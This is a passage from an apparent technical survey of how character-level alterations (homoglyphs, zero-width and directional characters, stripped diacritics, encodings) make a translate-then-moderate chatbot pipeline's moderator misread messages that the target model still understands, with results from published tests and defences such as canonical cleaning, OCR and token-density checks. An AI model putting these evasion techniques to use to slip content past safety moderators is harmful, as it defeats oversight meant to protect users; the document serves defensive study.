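Arabic and Hebrew are usually written without short vowels, so stripping the vowel marks often changes nothing. *Do Diacritics Matter?* (Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a collection of Arabic texts from several genres, 82.6% of words in children's books carry at least one mark, compared with 53.8% in poetry and only 1.3% in news.

Where the marks appear, they can distinguish words. Arabic *kātib* ("writer") and *kātab* ("he corresponded") differ only in a vowel mark. Religious texts and teaching materials often include all the vowel marks because readers need the exact pronunciation.

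Stripping can also damage Arabic text that has no vowel marks. The hamza, a sign for a glottal stop, can stand on another letter, and NFD separates it from that letter. Deleting the hamza turns *سأل* ("he asked") into *سال* ("it flowed"). Inoue and colleagues point out that leaving out a hamza counts as a spelling error, unlike leaving out a vowel mark.

The dots that distinguish Arabic consonants survive because Unicode treats them as part of the letter. But Unicode encodes the dot that separates Hebrew *shin* from *sin* as its own character, so a program can delete it (Gorman and Pinter, 2024, *Don't Touch My Diacritics*).

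### Letters that survive

Unicode does not decompose Vietnamese *đ*, Polish *ł* or Danish *ø* into a base letter and a separate stroke, so deleting accent marks leaves these letters unchanged. The Polish city name *Łódź* becomes *Łodz*, not *Lodz*.

Removing the vowel marks but keeping the letter *đ* preserves some distinctions. Vietnamese *đậu* ("bean") becomes *đau*, while *dâu* ("strawberry") becomes *dau*, so the two words remain distinct. But *đau* is also the normal spelling of the word for "pain".

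People who type Vietnamese without marks usually write a plain *d* for *đ*, but stripping marks leaves *đ* unchanged. A network whose preprocessing strips marks therefore still receives *đau* from writers who type the marks and *dau* from those who don't, even though the developer may have added stripping to merge such variants.

Some programs also replace letters such as *đ*, *ł* and *ø*. Gorman and Pinter describe a method that uses Unicode's character names. The name of *ł*, "Latin small letter L with stroke", begins with the name of *l*, "Latin small letter L", so the program replaces *ł* with *l*. Two components that both "remove diacritics" may therefore treat these letters differently.

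### How missing marks can mislead the translator

Suppose the bakery also wants its staff to answer questions about bananas, and a customer asks in Hindi, "क्या केक में केला है?" ("Is there banana in the cake?"). If the translator's front end follows BertNormalizer's rule, the network receives "कया कक म कला ह?", in which every word has changed and केला ("banana") has become कला ("art"). A translator trained on text in this form might still infer the meaning, but another might write something about art, leaving the moderator no mention of banana to flag. A target model that keeps the marks still receives the original question.

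Marks that are kept can still be hard to process. Llama 3's pre-split pattern cuts off an accent encoded as a separate character. GPT-2's pattern similarly breaks words at Devanagari vowel signs, according to *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026).

Accent stripping is probably more common in moderators, which developers often build on BERT, than in translators that use SentencePiece, whose built-in rules don't remove accents. Stripping does less damage in a moderator than in a translator, because the moderator receives English translations, which have few marks to lose. The loss matters mainly when the translator copies a foreign word into the English, or when the router misidentifies a short foreign message as English and skips translation.

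Stripping can also cause false flags, as it did for the customer named Mani. If the bakery flags complaints about hygiene, a customer who wants a *gâteau salé* (savoury cake) may have to wait for a member of staff because the moderator read *salé* as *sale* (dirty).

The marks can also be missing before any front end processes the text. Suppose a Vietnamese customer types "Toi muon mua banh dau", leaving out every mark. This could mean they want to buy bean cake (*bánh đậu*) or strawberry cake (*bánh dâu*). If they mentioned mung beans earlier in the conversation, the target model can work out which one they want, but a translator that receives only the latest message may choose strawberry cake.

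Here the two front ends process the text the same way, as in an ordinary mistranslation. A better translator, or one that also receives the earlier messages, can therefore solve the problem.

### Tests of translators

Gorman and Pinter used MarianNMT, a machine translation system, to translate Russian and Spanish sentences into Hebrew. Russian text normally omits stress marks, although dictionaries and textbooks use them. Adding one to a verb meaning "fall" made the system translate it as "grow", while a related verb was translated correctly only with the mark. In Spanish, leaving the accent off *burlándose* ("mocking") made the system use a masculine Hebrew verb for a feminine subject.

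These are a few examples from a preliminary survey, so we can't estimate an error rate from them. But they show that one mark can change a translation in either direction, and that it can affect the grammar as well as the word.

*Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) describes a larger comparison of Yorùbá-to-English translation models trained with and without diacritics on the same collections of text. The results were "not conclusive", although clean, fully marked input seemed useful when the training data came from a very different field. Such a comparison understates the risk in a pipeline that feeds unmarked text to a translator trained on marked text, because a model trained on unmarked text has had a chance to adapt to it.

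*Interplay of Machine Translation, Diacritics, and Diacritization* (2024) notes that removing diacritics has raised BLEU scores in some earlier work and can help when training data is scarce or words are missing from the vocabulary. It calls the choice between keeping and removing them an open question.

### Tests of classifiers and language models

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Vietnamese. *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (Ha, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that choose a label from a list instead of writing text. The 13 tasks included hate speech detection, sentiment analysis and recognizing what a user wants. Performance was measured by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

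| Change to the text | Average loss of macro-F1 across the four models |
|---|---|
| Informal abbreviations | 0.47 to 1.10 points |
| Typing errors | 2.87 to 4.54 points |
| No diacritics | 9.51 to 15.47 points |

Removing diacritics changed about 18% of characters, far more than either of the other two treatments (typing errors changed 5%), so a larger loss is not surprising. The researchers also replaced *đ* with *d*, which neither of Hugging Face's tools does, so their test is closer to a message typed without marks than to the output of a front end.

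When the marks were removed, the average score of the strongest model, JEV, fell from 69.4 to 59.9, and its score on ViHSD, a hate speech dataset, fell by 16.1 points. GLiNER's score on that dataset barely changed, but only because the model already labelled 6,678 of the 6,680 comments as hate. The test shows that a Vietnamese moderation model can become much less accurate when users leave out the marks, but it doesn't measure how much a translator would lose, because the models read the Vietnamese directly.

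Arabic gives nearly the opposite result. Inoue and colleagues gave nine language models three sets of multiple-choice questions on school subjects, Arab culture and trustworthiness. Each question came in three versions, one without vowel marks, one with the few its author had used, and one with a full set added by a program.

| Model | No marks | Original marks | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
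| ALLaM (7B) | 63.5% | 63.6% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 58.3% | 58.4% | 46.0% |
| Average of all nine | 62.7% | 62.8% | 56.2% |

Removing the original marks made a statistically significant difference in only five of 27 comparisons, and one of those was an improvement. Most questions had no marks to remove, but removal also made little difference on the questions that had them, where average accuracy was 67.0% without marks and 67.4% with them.

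Adding full marks lowered accuracy partly because the marks split words into more tokens. In a separate collection of texts, GPT-4o's tokenizer used an average of 2.4 tokens per Arabic word without marks and 6.3 with full marks. Some of the drop may also come from mistakes in the added marks, since the program that adds them gets only 88.9% of words right.

If a translator strips the marks from a fully marked Arabic message and the target model keeps them, the translator may therefore end up with easier text than the model, as with the full-width letters in the earlier example.

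Newer models don't always handle fully vowelled text well. *When Similar Means Different* (2026) tested models on related or similar-looking words in Arabic and Hebrew. Adding diacritics hardly affected their ability to identify words with a common origin. But when the models had to distinguish meanings, diacritics lowered accuracy by 45.9 points for GPT-5.4, 29.9 for GPT-4o and 9.4 for DeepSeek-v4-pro. GPT-4o's accuracy had barely changed in Inoue and colleagues' tests, so results from one task may not carry over to another.

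Asking a model to restore missing marks tests more directly whether it can infer them from context. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Diacritic Restoration in Romanian Texts* (2025) compared models with a baseline called Echo, which returns the stripped text unchanged. According to *Yo-ByT5* (2026), several models scored below that baseline. *Yo-ByT5* also describes a test of 12 language models on Arabic and Yorùbá, in which several did better than specialized programs, but smaller ones often invented or damaged text.

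A model can still understand a word whose marks it cannot restore. Romanian speakers often type without diacritics. Gorman and Pinter cite a study in which BioMistral, a medical language model, defined Romanian medical terms better when they were written without diacritics. It also tended to give the correctly marked spelling in brackets before the definition.

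## What have tests on translators, classifiers and language models measured?

A divergence matters only if the moderator misses a message that the target model understands. Researchers have mostly studied these two conditions separately. Some have measured how altered characters affect translators and classifiers, and others how well language models understand damaged text.

### The 2021 experiments

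Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested eight systems with four kinds of change that a reader would be unlikely to notice:

- an added invisible character, such as a zero-width space
- a letter replaced with a homoglyph
- letters stored in the wrong order, with directional controls that make a screen show them in the right one
- an extra character followed by a backspace, which hides it in some programs

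The researchers made zero to five changes to each text. They used an automated search to find changes that greatly worsened each system's output, so their results don't show how often stray characters in ordinary messages cause errors. The results also don't show the worst possible case, because a longer search might have found more damaging changes.

In some tests, the researchers chose a wrong answer in advance and counted how often the system gave it. This wrong answer is labeled "chosen answer" in the table.

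| System | Task | Texts | Result with up to five changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's Fairseq | English-to-French translation | 500 | Quality fell with all four kinds of change |
| Google Translate, Microsoft Azure | Translation | 20 | Quality fell on both services |
| IBM's toxicity classifier | Detecting toxic comments | 250 | Performance fell by up to 75%; invisible characters had no effect |
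| Google's Perspective | Detecting toxic comments | 50 | Detection fell |
| RoBERTa | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 100 | Chosen answer in up to 80.0% of cases |
| BERT | Finding names in a text | 500 | Chosen answer in up to 90.2% of cases; invisible characters had no effect |
| DistilBERT | Recognizing emotions | 500 | Chosen answer in up to 79.2% of cases; invisible characters had no effect |

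The changes had less effect on RoBERTa than the result suggests. The researchers targeted each of the three possible answers in turn, including the correct one, so the model would have given the targeted answer about a third of the time even with unchanged text.

The paper shows the losses in translation quality in graphs, without listing the figures. The researchers concluded that one change can significantly reduce a system's performance and that three can make most systems practically useless. But they tested Fairseq on translation from English to French, while a pipeline usually translates into English. Their tests of Google Translate and Azure were small because each translation cost money. They could also choose changes that made Fairseq take at least twice as long, which would delay the safety check in a pipeline.

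Changes that the search found on Google Translate also worsened Azure's translations, and vice versa, so a developer can't assume that switching to another company's translator will solve the problem. However, a change that disrupts many systems may also stop the target model from understanding the message.

Invisible characters did not affect IBM's classifier, BERT or DistilBERT. Boucher and colleagues suggest that these models had seen such characters in training, or that their tokenizers ignored them. Altıntaş and colleagues later found that multilingual BERT's tokenizer normalizes or removes zero-width characters, which fits the second explanation. A moderator with such a tokenizer would read English text correctly even if it contained zero-width characters. But in a pipeline the translator comes first, and invisible characters made Fairseq's translations worse, so the moderator could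 still receive a poor translation.

When letters are reordered or hidden letters are added, the translator and the target model both receive the wrong letters, but they can still interpret the message differently if one is better at guessing the intended word.

*Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) reprints these experiments and adds a test of two search engines. Boucher published altered copies of encyclopedia articles and searched for their ordinary titles. Google found at least 98% of the indexed pages that had joiners or non-joiners between the letters, but none with zero-width spaces. Bing found none of the pages with any of the three. The test shows that commercial systems can treat the same invisible character in opposite ways, and that one system can treat two similar characters differently, although it did not cover translators.

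### Translators since 2021

Newer translators handle typing errors much better than older ones. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) compared four kinds of system: the small OPUS models, each trained for one language pair; Meta's NLLB; Tower, a language model adapted for translation; and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They added errors to between 10% and 100% of the words in test sentences. They scored the translations with COMET, a neural model that compares a translation with the original and with a reference translation.

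On text without errors, the four systems scored within 1.5 points of one another when translating from Portuguese to English. The table shows how many points each would lose if every word contained an error, according to a line fitted to the results.

| Error in every Portuguese word | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 64.0 | 20.3 | 28.8 | 6.8 |
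| One letter left out | 53.2 | 18.5 | 20.8 | 7.1 |
| One letter typed twice | 35.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| A neighbouring key pressed instead | 66.0 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 10.3 |

A pipeline should avoid pairing a translator like OPUS with a target model that reads as well as GPT-3.5, because the target model can then understand many messages that reach the moderator as poor English. A developer who chose between these systems by their scores on clean text would see little reason not to use the smallest and cheapest.

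Size explains only part of the difference. M2M, a multilingual translator with 1.2 billion parameters, lost nearly as much as OPUS, while a 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB did about as well as the 3.3-billion-parameter version in the table. Tokenization may also contribute. When Peters and Martins replaced letters with characters from neighbouring keys, the average Portuguese word went from 1.29 tokens to 2.62 in OPUS, but only from 1.53 to 2.21 in NLLB.

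The better translators' mistakes can also be hard to notice. As the researchers swapped more letters in French text, NLLB and GPT-3.5 translated it less accurately but still produced fluent English.

Translation direction can matter too. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open language models in 12 languages, with errors based on each language's keyboard. The models were more robust when translating from English than into English, the direction most pipelines need. Tower showed the same pattern in Peters and Martins's tests. When letters were swapped in every word, it lost 26 to 29 points translating into English and 17 to 19 points translating out of English. NLLB lost about 18 to 23 points in either direction, so the greater weakness when translating into English may be more common in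 language models than in dedicated translators.

None of these tests included homoglyphs or invisible characters. A typing error usually produces another letter from the same alphabet, which is less likely than a Cyrillic homoglyph to become an unknown token.

*Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025) did test look-alike letters. To imitate damaged manuscripts and scanning errors, the researchers gave each Coptic letter a 10% chance of being replaced by one with a similar shape, and smaller chances of being deleted or swapped with its neighbour. Scores fell by about 20% on average for translators trained on little or no noise, and by 53% for one of them on one measure. Translators trained on more noise lost only about 6%, but did less well on clean text. The look-alikes were other Coptic letters, so this test too is easier than one with letters from another alphabet.

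Training a translator on noisy text in one language may help it handle noisy text in others. *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?* (2023) found that robustness to character errors is more likely to carry over between related languages. Training on misspelled Spanish might therefore help a translator with misspelled Portuguese, but would probably help less with misspelled Bengali.

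### A classifier test from 2026

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (October 2026), Creanga and Dinu tested a RoBERTa classifier that detects AI-written English. It detected all the machine-written samples when they contained ordinary characters. It detected 87% after the researchers replaced 5% of the characters with homoglyphs, and 59% after they replaced 20%. Replacing 30% did not lower the detection rate further.

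These texts contained many more changes than the 2021 texts. A rate of 5% meant about 15 replaced letters in an average text, and 20% meant about 60. The researchers suggest that rare and unknown tokens caused the drop.

The same paper shows how such a failure can go unnoticed. Another detector began by extracting the verbs from each text. When homoglyphs replaced 30% of the characters, the extraction program failed on only 5.2% of texts, but most of the verbs it returned were different, with an overlap of 0.30 with the original verbs (1 would mean an identical set). A pipeline that only checks whether each component produced output would not catch this.

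The result for RoBERTa does not give a miss rate for safety moderators, for several reasons:

- The detector judges how a text is written, while a safety moderator judges what it means. Creanga and Dinu link the detector's scores to the variety of its vocabulary, and they found that changing single words hardly ever helped a text escape. A safety verdict may depend on one word, such as *maní*, so a single homoglyph could matter more.
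- The detector read the altered text directly, whereas a pipeline's moderator usually reads a translation. The test is more relevant to English messages that skip the translator.
- The detector was unreliable even on normal text. It wrongly labelled 76.3% of formal human writing as AI-written, so part of its perfect score came from flagging too much.

The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the effect, reporting that 41% of samples escaped in the main test but 30% in a later comparison at the detector's default threshold. It covers one main detector and one language. The Vietnamese tests described earlier, which included hate speech, are closer to moderation, but they removed diacritics instead of replacing letters with homoglyphs.

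### How well language models understand damaged text

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, wanted to discourage students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. They placed invisible characters after every visible character of a question, so that it looked normal on screen but was hard for a model to read. They tested language models on altered versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

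| Model | Ordinary text | One invisible character after each visible one | Three after each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 96.4% | 79.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 57.5% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% |

All five models did well on ordinary text, but when an invisible character followed each visible one, their accuracy ranged from 10% to almost 89%. The best translator for a pipeline could therefore depend on which target model it protects. If DeepSeek-Reasoner replaced Llama 3.1, the target model would read far more altered messages correctly, even with the same translator and moderator.

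The invisible characters break words into single letters and add tokens unrelated to the question. To separate these effects, Zhuo and colleagues also gave some models clean text with every character as its own token. Llama 3.1 70B still scored 88.3%, and Qwen3-32B scored 93.0%, compared with 95.6% normally. Smaller models lost more, with Llama 3.1 8B falling from 82.8% to 69.6%. For the large models, the unusual splits did little harm, and most of the loss caused by the invisible characters came from the extra tokens.

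This helps explain how the target model can still read a message that its tokenizer splits into many small pieces. It also suggests that removing invisible characters may help a translator more than changing how it splits words, although the researchers did not test translators.

Some models tried to repair the text before answering. Qwen3-30B, without its reasoning mode, wrote out a cleaned version of the problem in 67.3% of its responses, though often with mistakes. The responses that included a cleaned version were correct 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for the others. Llama 3.1 70B attempted a cleaned version in only 5% of its responses. A dedicated translator produces only the translation, so it can't write out a corrected original first.

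Adding background irrelevant to the answer lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy on altered text from 57.5% to as little as 22.3%. The same background in ordinary characters made no difference. A model may therefore understand a short altered question but fail on the same question inside a long message.

These scores don't measure how often a model would understand a chat message. A model that misreads one number in a mathematics problem gets the answer wrong even if it has understood everything else, while the bakery's chatbot needs only to recognize the word for peanuts. An invisible character after every visible one also does far more damage than a single one in the middle of *maní*.

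Studies also find that language models can cope with many visible errors. According to *Word Form Matters* (2025), they can often understand words with scrambled letters, much as people can. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) put errors into as many as 16 tokens of texts that the models had handled correctly. Larger models kept more of their accuracy than smaller ones, but all lost some.

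The effect of errors in the text also depends on the task. When Zhao and colleagues added errors at a rate of 10%, Qwen models judged whether one sentence follows from another almost as well as before. On mathematics problems, adding errors at a rate of 70% reduced their accuracy from around 40% to around 27%. The researchers also found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, improved results on clean text but may make models more sensitive to errors.

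Most of these tests measured whether a model can read text despite the noise, whereas Graves's tests measured whether it can recover a hidden message. The models in the comprehension studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the target models in today's pipelines may read damaged text better than these results suggest.

### Why separate results do not give the overall rate

Suppose a researcher sends a moderator 100 altered messages that it should flag, and it misses 40. In a separate test, the target model understands 90 of the same 100. The researcher can't tell from these totals how many messages were both missed and understood, because that depends on which ten the model failed to understand.

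| Messages the model did not understand | Missed by the moderator and understood by the model |
|---|---|
| All 10 were among the 40 missed | 30 |
| 4 were among the 40 missed, and 6 among the 60 flagged | 36 |
| All 10 were among the 60 flagged | 40 |

The overlap is therefore between 30% and 40%. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, but this is correct only if the two results are independent, meaning that the model understands missed messages just as often as flagged ones. In general, if the moderator misses a share *m* and the model understands a share *u*, the limits are:

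max(0, m + u − 1) ≤ overlap ≤ min(m, u)

The moderator's misses and the target model's failures are unlikely to be independent, because a badly damaged message tends to be harder for both the translator and the model. The moderator may therefore miss the same messages that the model fails to understand, which would move the overlap towards 30%. But if the translator's front end deletes a kind of character that the model reads easily, the model may understand nearly every message that the moderator misses, and the overlap would move towards 40%.

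The range can be much wider. If the model understood only 57.5% of the messages, the rate at which Qwen3-30B solved altered mathematics problems, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 40%. The developer could then learn little from the two rates about whether the pipeline was failing.

Some of the 40 misses may also be unrelated to the altered characters. Suppose the moderator misses 15 of the same 100 messages when they are in ordinary characters. The changes caused 25 new misses if it misses all 15 again in the altered version, and 40 if it catches them all. The researcher has to compare the two versions message by message to find out how many misses the changes caused.

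The published results are even harder to combine than those in this example, because each study used different texts and changes. Boucher and colleagues searched separately for changes that damaged each system, while Peters and Martins used typing errors and Zhuo and colleagues altered every character.

The tests also measured different things. A loss of BLEU or COMET points can't be converted into a number of missed messages. A poor translation may still keep the one word the moderator needs, as X-Guard's translation from Maithili kept the idea of damage to a building. An almost perfect translation may lose only that word, which would barely affect its score.

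### The missing end-to-end test

A direct test of a translate-then-moderate pipeline would send the same altered messages along both paths and record the moderator's verdict and the target model's answer for each message. A limited search of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no such test, though one may exist elsewhere.

*CultureGuard* (2025) comes closest among recent work. Its developers used Google Translate to turn English safety examples into other languages, then translated them back. A classifier labelled the original and back-translated English as safe or unsafe, and the developers kept only the examples whose label stayed the same. This procedure shows whether translation changes the label, but the developers used it to clean training data. They used text with ordinary characters and did not test how a target model answered it.

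The X-Guard test on translated items, described earlier, has the same limits. It covers the whole checking path, but Upadhayay and Behzadan did not alter the characters or test what a target model understood.

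## Which defences make both parts read the same text, and what do they cost?

A builder can address divergence by cleaning each message once, as soon as it arrives, and giving every component the result, called the canonical text. This text stays in the user's language, so the target model can still reply in that language.

### One canonical text for every component

If *n* is the cleaning program, the two paths from the first section become:

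C(T(a(n(x))))

M(b(n(x)))

The translator and the target model both have to receive the cleaned text, n(x). If the builder cleans only the translator's copy, the target model still receives everything the cleaning removed, so the cleaning itself makes the two copies differ. The removed text could include instructions hidden in invisible characters, which some models with a code tool followed in Graves's tests.

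Suppose a customer asks "¿La torta lleva maní?" and has copied the last word from a web page that put a zero-width space after *ma* and stored the accent separately. A cleaning program could work in this order:

1. Check that the message is valid UTF-8.
2. Delete or replace invisible characters, according to the builder's rules.
3. Normalize the text, for example to NFC.
4. Replace look-alike letters, if the rules cover them, and normalize again.

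The second step removes the zero-width space, and the third combines the accent with its letter. Both front ends then start from the usual four code points of *maní*.

The program should also leave text unchanged if it has already cleaned it, so that n(n(x)) = n(x), because another component may repeat the cleaning. It should clean earlier messages and any documents that the chatbot adds to its prompt, since a menu file can contain stray characters as easily as a customer's question.

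Two differences remain, because *a* and *b* still run after the cleaning. First, a front end may have its own normalizer. If the moderator or translator strips accents, it will strip them from the canonical text too. The builder can check for this by testing whether each front end changes the canonical text. The builder can't always switch off the unwanted step, because a network trained on stripped text may handle accented words badly.

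Second, the tokenizers may still split the same word differently. Choosing components that share a tokenizer removes this difference. For example, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open safety classifier built on Qwen3.5, which probably splits text the same way as a Qwen3.5 target model. A builder could also use the target model as the translator. This costs more to run than a small dedicated translator, and a general-purpose model may refuse to translate a toxic message, as Llama 3.1 sometimes did in Meta's tests.

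Cleaning rules have to preserve the meaning of the text as well as remove differences between what the translator and the target model read. A program that deleted every character outside the English alphabet would give both the same input, but it would erase a question written in Hindi.

### Delete, replace, reject or flag

A cleaning program can respond to an unusual character in four ways.

| Response | Example | Cost to ordinary users | What it can leave open |
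|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Remove a zero-width space from *maní* | Two words may join, or a word may lose its normal spelling | Invisible characters missing from the list |
| Replace | Turn a full-width *A* into an ordinary one | A wrong replacement changes the meaning without warning | Look-alikes missing from the table |
| Reject | Refuse a message with ill-formed UTF-8 | The customer has to send the message again | Differences in how front ends treat the accepted characters |
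| Flag | Send a message with a directional override to staff | The customer waits, and staff spend time on harmless messages | Problems that staff can't see on the screen |

Deleting or replacing a character works best when it has only one sensible reading, as a full-width *A* does. Rejecting a message works best when it contains something no ordinary user needs to send. Rejection works poorly for invisible characters, because a customer who has pasted one can't see what to correct. The chat program could instead show the cleaned message and ask the customer to confirm it.

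Some old control characters need a fifth response, which is to carry them out. In the earlier Unix manual example, deleting the backspaces turned *maní* into *mmaanníí*, but letting each backspace erase the letter before it gives *maní*. The paper reporting the 2021 experiments recommends either this or a warning, on the grounds that few applications are likely to need such characters.

Flagging can create a lot of work even when few messages are unusual. If the bakery receives 10,000 messages a day and 1% contain a harmless stray character, the staff have 100 extra messages to read. So the program should not flag differences it can repair safely, such as an accent stored separately from its letter.

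### Rules that spare ordinary writing

The 2021 researchers argued that invisible characters generally don't affect meaning, and that many applications could remove a standard set. That is reasonable for English, but the set they tested included the joiner and the non-joiner. The non-joiner is useless in most languages but common in Persian, as *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) points out.

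The table sets broad cleaning rules beside narrower ones, using examples from earlier sections.

| Broad rule | Effect on harmless text | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all joiners and non-joiners | Persian *mi-khāham* ("I want") loses the break between its parts; Sinhala *Sri* loses its usual form; a woman cook becomes a woman and a frying pan | Keep non-joiners between Persian letters, both characters after a virama, and joiners inside recognized emoji |
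| Delete all variation selectors and tags | A family name loses its preferred character shape; the flag of England becomes a black flag | Keep the combinations on Unicode's lists |
| Delete all combining marks | Hindi *kelā* ("banana") becomes a different word | Keep the marks and use NFC |
| Replace all Cyrillic look-alikes | Normal Russian becomes a mixture of alphabets | Replace them only in words whose other letters are Latin |
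| Delete all directional controls | In Arabic text, staff see "+Choco" instead of "Choco+" | Delete them from the networks' copy, keep them for display, and flag overrides |
| Apply NFKC to everything | "2¼ cups" becomes "21⁄4 cups" | Use NFC, with separate rules for full-width letters and ligatures |

The broad rules do almost no harm to English text, but they can damage most of what someone writes in Hindi. For Persian, replacing the non-joiner with a space is probably safer than deleting it. For Arabic, a rule that deletes vowel marks should keep the hamza.

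Directional controls need particular care in Arabic. The 2021 researchers suggested rearranging letters into the order they appear on screen, which corrects an English or Spanish word inside an override. But Arabic runs from right to left, so a program that saved the displayed letters from left to right would store every Arabic word backwards, and neither network could be expected to read it.

A draft of the Unicode security standard by Davis and Suignard has a section on "limited contexts" for joining characters in identifiers. A chat program can also check the neighbouring characters, but it needs its own rules for emoji and running text. For look-alikes, a library described in docs.rs' *unicode-security 0.1.2* implements the standard's mixed-script check, including its exceptions for Japanese and Korean.

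Narrow rules take more work to write and maintain, and they leave in some characters that the front ends may treat differently. For example, if the canonical text keeps a Persian non-joiner, the translator's front end may still turn it into a space while the target model keeps it. The builder accepts this small possible divergence to preserve the user's spelling, and should test how much it matters.

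Recording the exact rules lets a builder check whether two programs that both "replace look-alikes" make the same replacements. If developers claim to follow the Unicode Consortium's method for detecting look-alikes but change its mapping table, the Consortium requires them to list every mapping they added or removed.

### Cleaning live messages and training data

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a classifier for detecting AI-written English, contains the most detailed recent test of cleaning. Its cleaning program replaced look-alike characters, simplified quotation marks, dashes and fractions, removed combining marks and format characters, and collapsed repeated spaces.

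The researchers trained otherwise identical models on original or cleaned text and tested each model on both. The hidden test set had 672,000 items, including texts with twelve kinds of alteration. The table shows the share of AI-written texts detected with each combination of training and test text when the researchers allowed the model to wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

| Training text | Test text | Detected |
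|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Original | 79.48% |
| Original | Original | 93.78% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.52% |
| Original | Cleaned | 96.57% |

Cleaning the test text helped both models. Cleaning the training text made detection worse, because it turned many altered examples into exact copies of the originals. The researchers then removed these duplicates, which reduced a sample of 1,892 texts to 1,223. The cleaned collection contained no homoglyphs or zero-width spaces, so a model trained on it detected only 11.05% of uncleaned texts with homoglyphs and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. Training on original text raised these rates to 85.78% and 73.80%. Adding cleaning at test time brought both to 96.98%, the same as for unaltered text.

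This suggests that a developer should keep altered examples in a moderator's training data and still clean live messages. The training then gives some protection if someone later forgets the cleaning step or a software update disables it. Training on cleaned text and then not cleaning live messages is the worst combination in the table.

Almost all of the benefit came from the homoglyphs and zero-width spaces, two of the twelve alterations. On three other test sets without such characters, the model trained on original text averaged 93.14% accuracy with cleaning and 93.17% without it, so cleaning barely reduced accuracy on ordinary English.

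Mady and colleagues trained each combination only once. When they repeated training for one model with three random starting points, its results on this measure varied by up to 10.68 points. The 15-point gain that cleaning gave the model trained on cleaned text is therefore more convincing than the gain of less than three points for the other model.

They also tested only English, and say that the method may not work on non-Latin scripts. Because the program removes combining marks, a multilingual pipeline would need a different version. The near-zero cost in this test does not apply to that version.

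Cleaning also works only for the cases its rules cover. *Antares-Smaug* (2026), which tested several cleaning programs, reports that such programs miss new variations of the alterations they were designed to handle.

### Drawing the text and reading it back

A builder can draw each message as an image and use optical character recognition (OCR) to convert it back into text, which avoids having to list troublesome characters. This removes invisible characters and puts letters that a screen would rearrange into the order a reader sees.

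The 2021 researchers tested OCR as a defence on the altered English sentences they had already used against Facebook's Fairseq translator, 500 for each kind of change. They applied control codes such as backspace, drew the text in a font with wide Unicode coverage, and read it with Tesseract, an open-source OCR program they had trained further on that font. This stopped all the invisible-character, reordering and deletion attacks, and most of the homoglyph attacks.

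The OCR defence also lowered the BLEU score for unaltered sentences by 6.2%, because the OCR program sometimes misread ordinary text. It misread homoglyphs even more often, so the defence gave less protection to sentences that contained more of them. The researchers expected a better OCR program to reduce the drop in BLEU score, and current programs may do so.

The result concerns English text drawn in one font. A multilingual service would need accurate OCR for every script its users write, and for emoji. Even perfect OCR can't always identify the alphabet from the image alone. The Spanish *oca* ("goose") and the Russian *оса* ("wasp") can look identical, so the program has to use the surrounding words to choose an alphabet. *When Vision Fails* (2023) adds that builders must specify the font, text size and image dimensions, and support control characters and right-to-left text.

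If OCR output becomes the canonical text, its mistakes reach the chatbot as well. A customer who orders three cakes may get eight if OCR misreads the number. If only the translator receives the OCR output, the order stays correct, but the target model still receives any invisible characters in the original. A builder could instead use OCR only as a check, sending the cleaned text to both components and flagging a message when OCR gives a substantially different reading.

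### Counting characters per token

Some checks flag suspicious text without repairing it. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) propose dividing the number of characters in a message by the number of tokens. Unfamiliar text splits into short tokens, so a low average is a warning sign. In one example, a 613-character English passage takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. An encoded version of the same length takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

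The researchers applied five ciphers or encodings to each of about 20,000 English prompts. For each tokenizer, they then chose the threshold that best separated ordinary prompts from encoded ones.

| Tokenizer | Threshold, in characters per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% |

The target model has to tokenize the message anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. But these results are for whole prompts in encodings such as Base64, so they don't measure how well the check detects homoglyphs or invisible characters, which may affect only one word. If a 480-character message takes 100 tokens and a changed letter splits one word into three tokens instead of one, the average falls only from 4.8 to 4.7 characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan also describe a sliding window, which calculates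 the average over a few tokens at a time. This can find a short unusual passage inside a normal message, but it also makes rare names and abbreviations more likely to cause false alarms.

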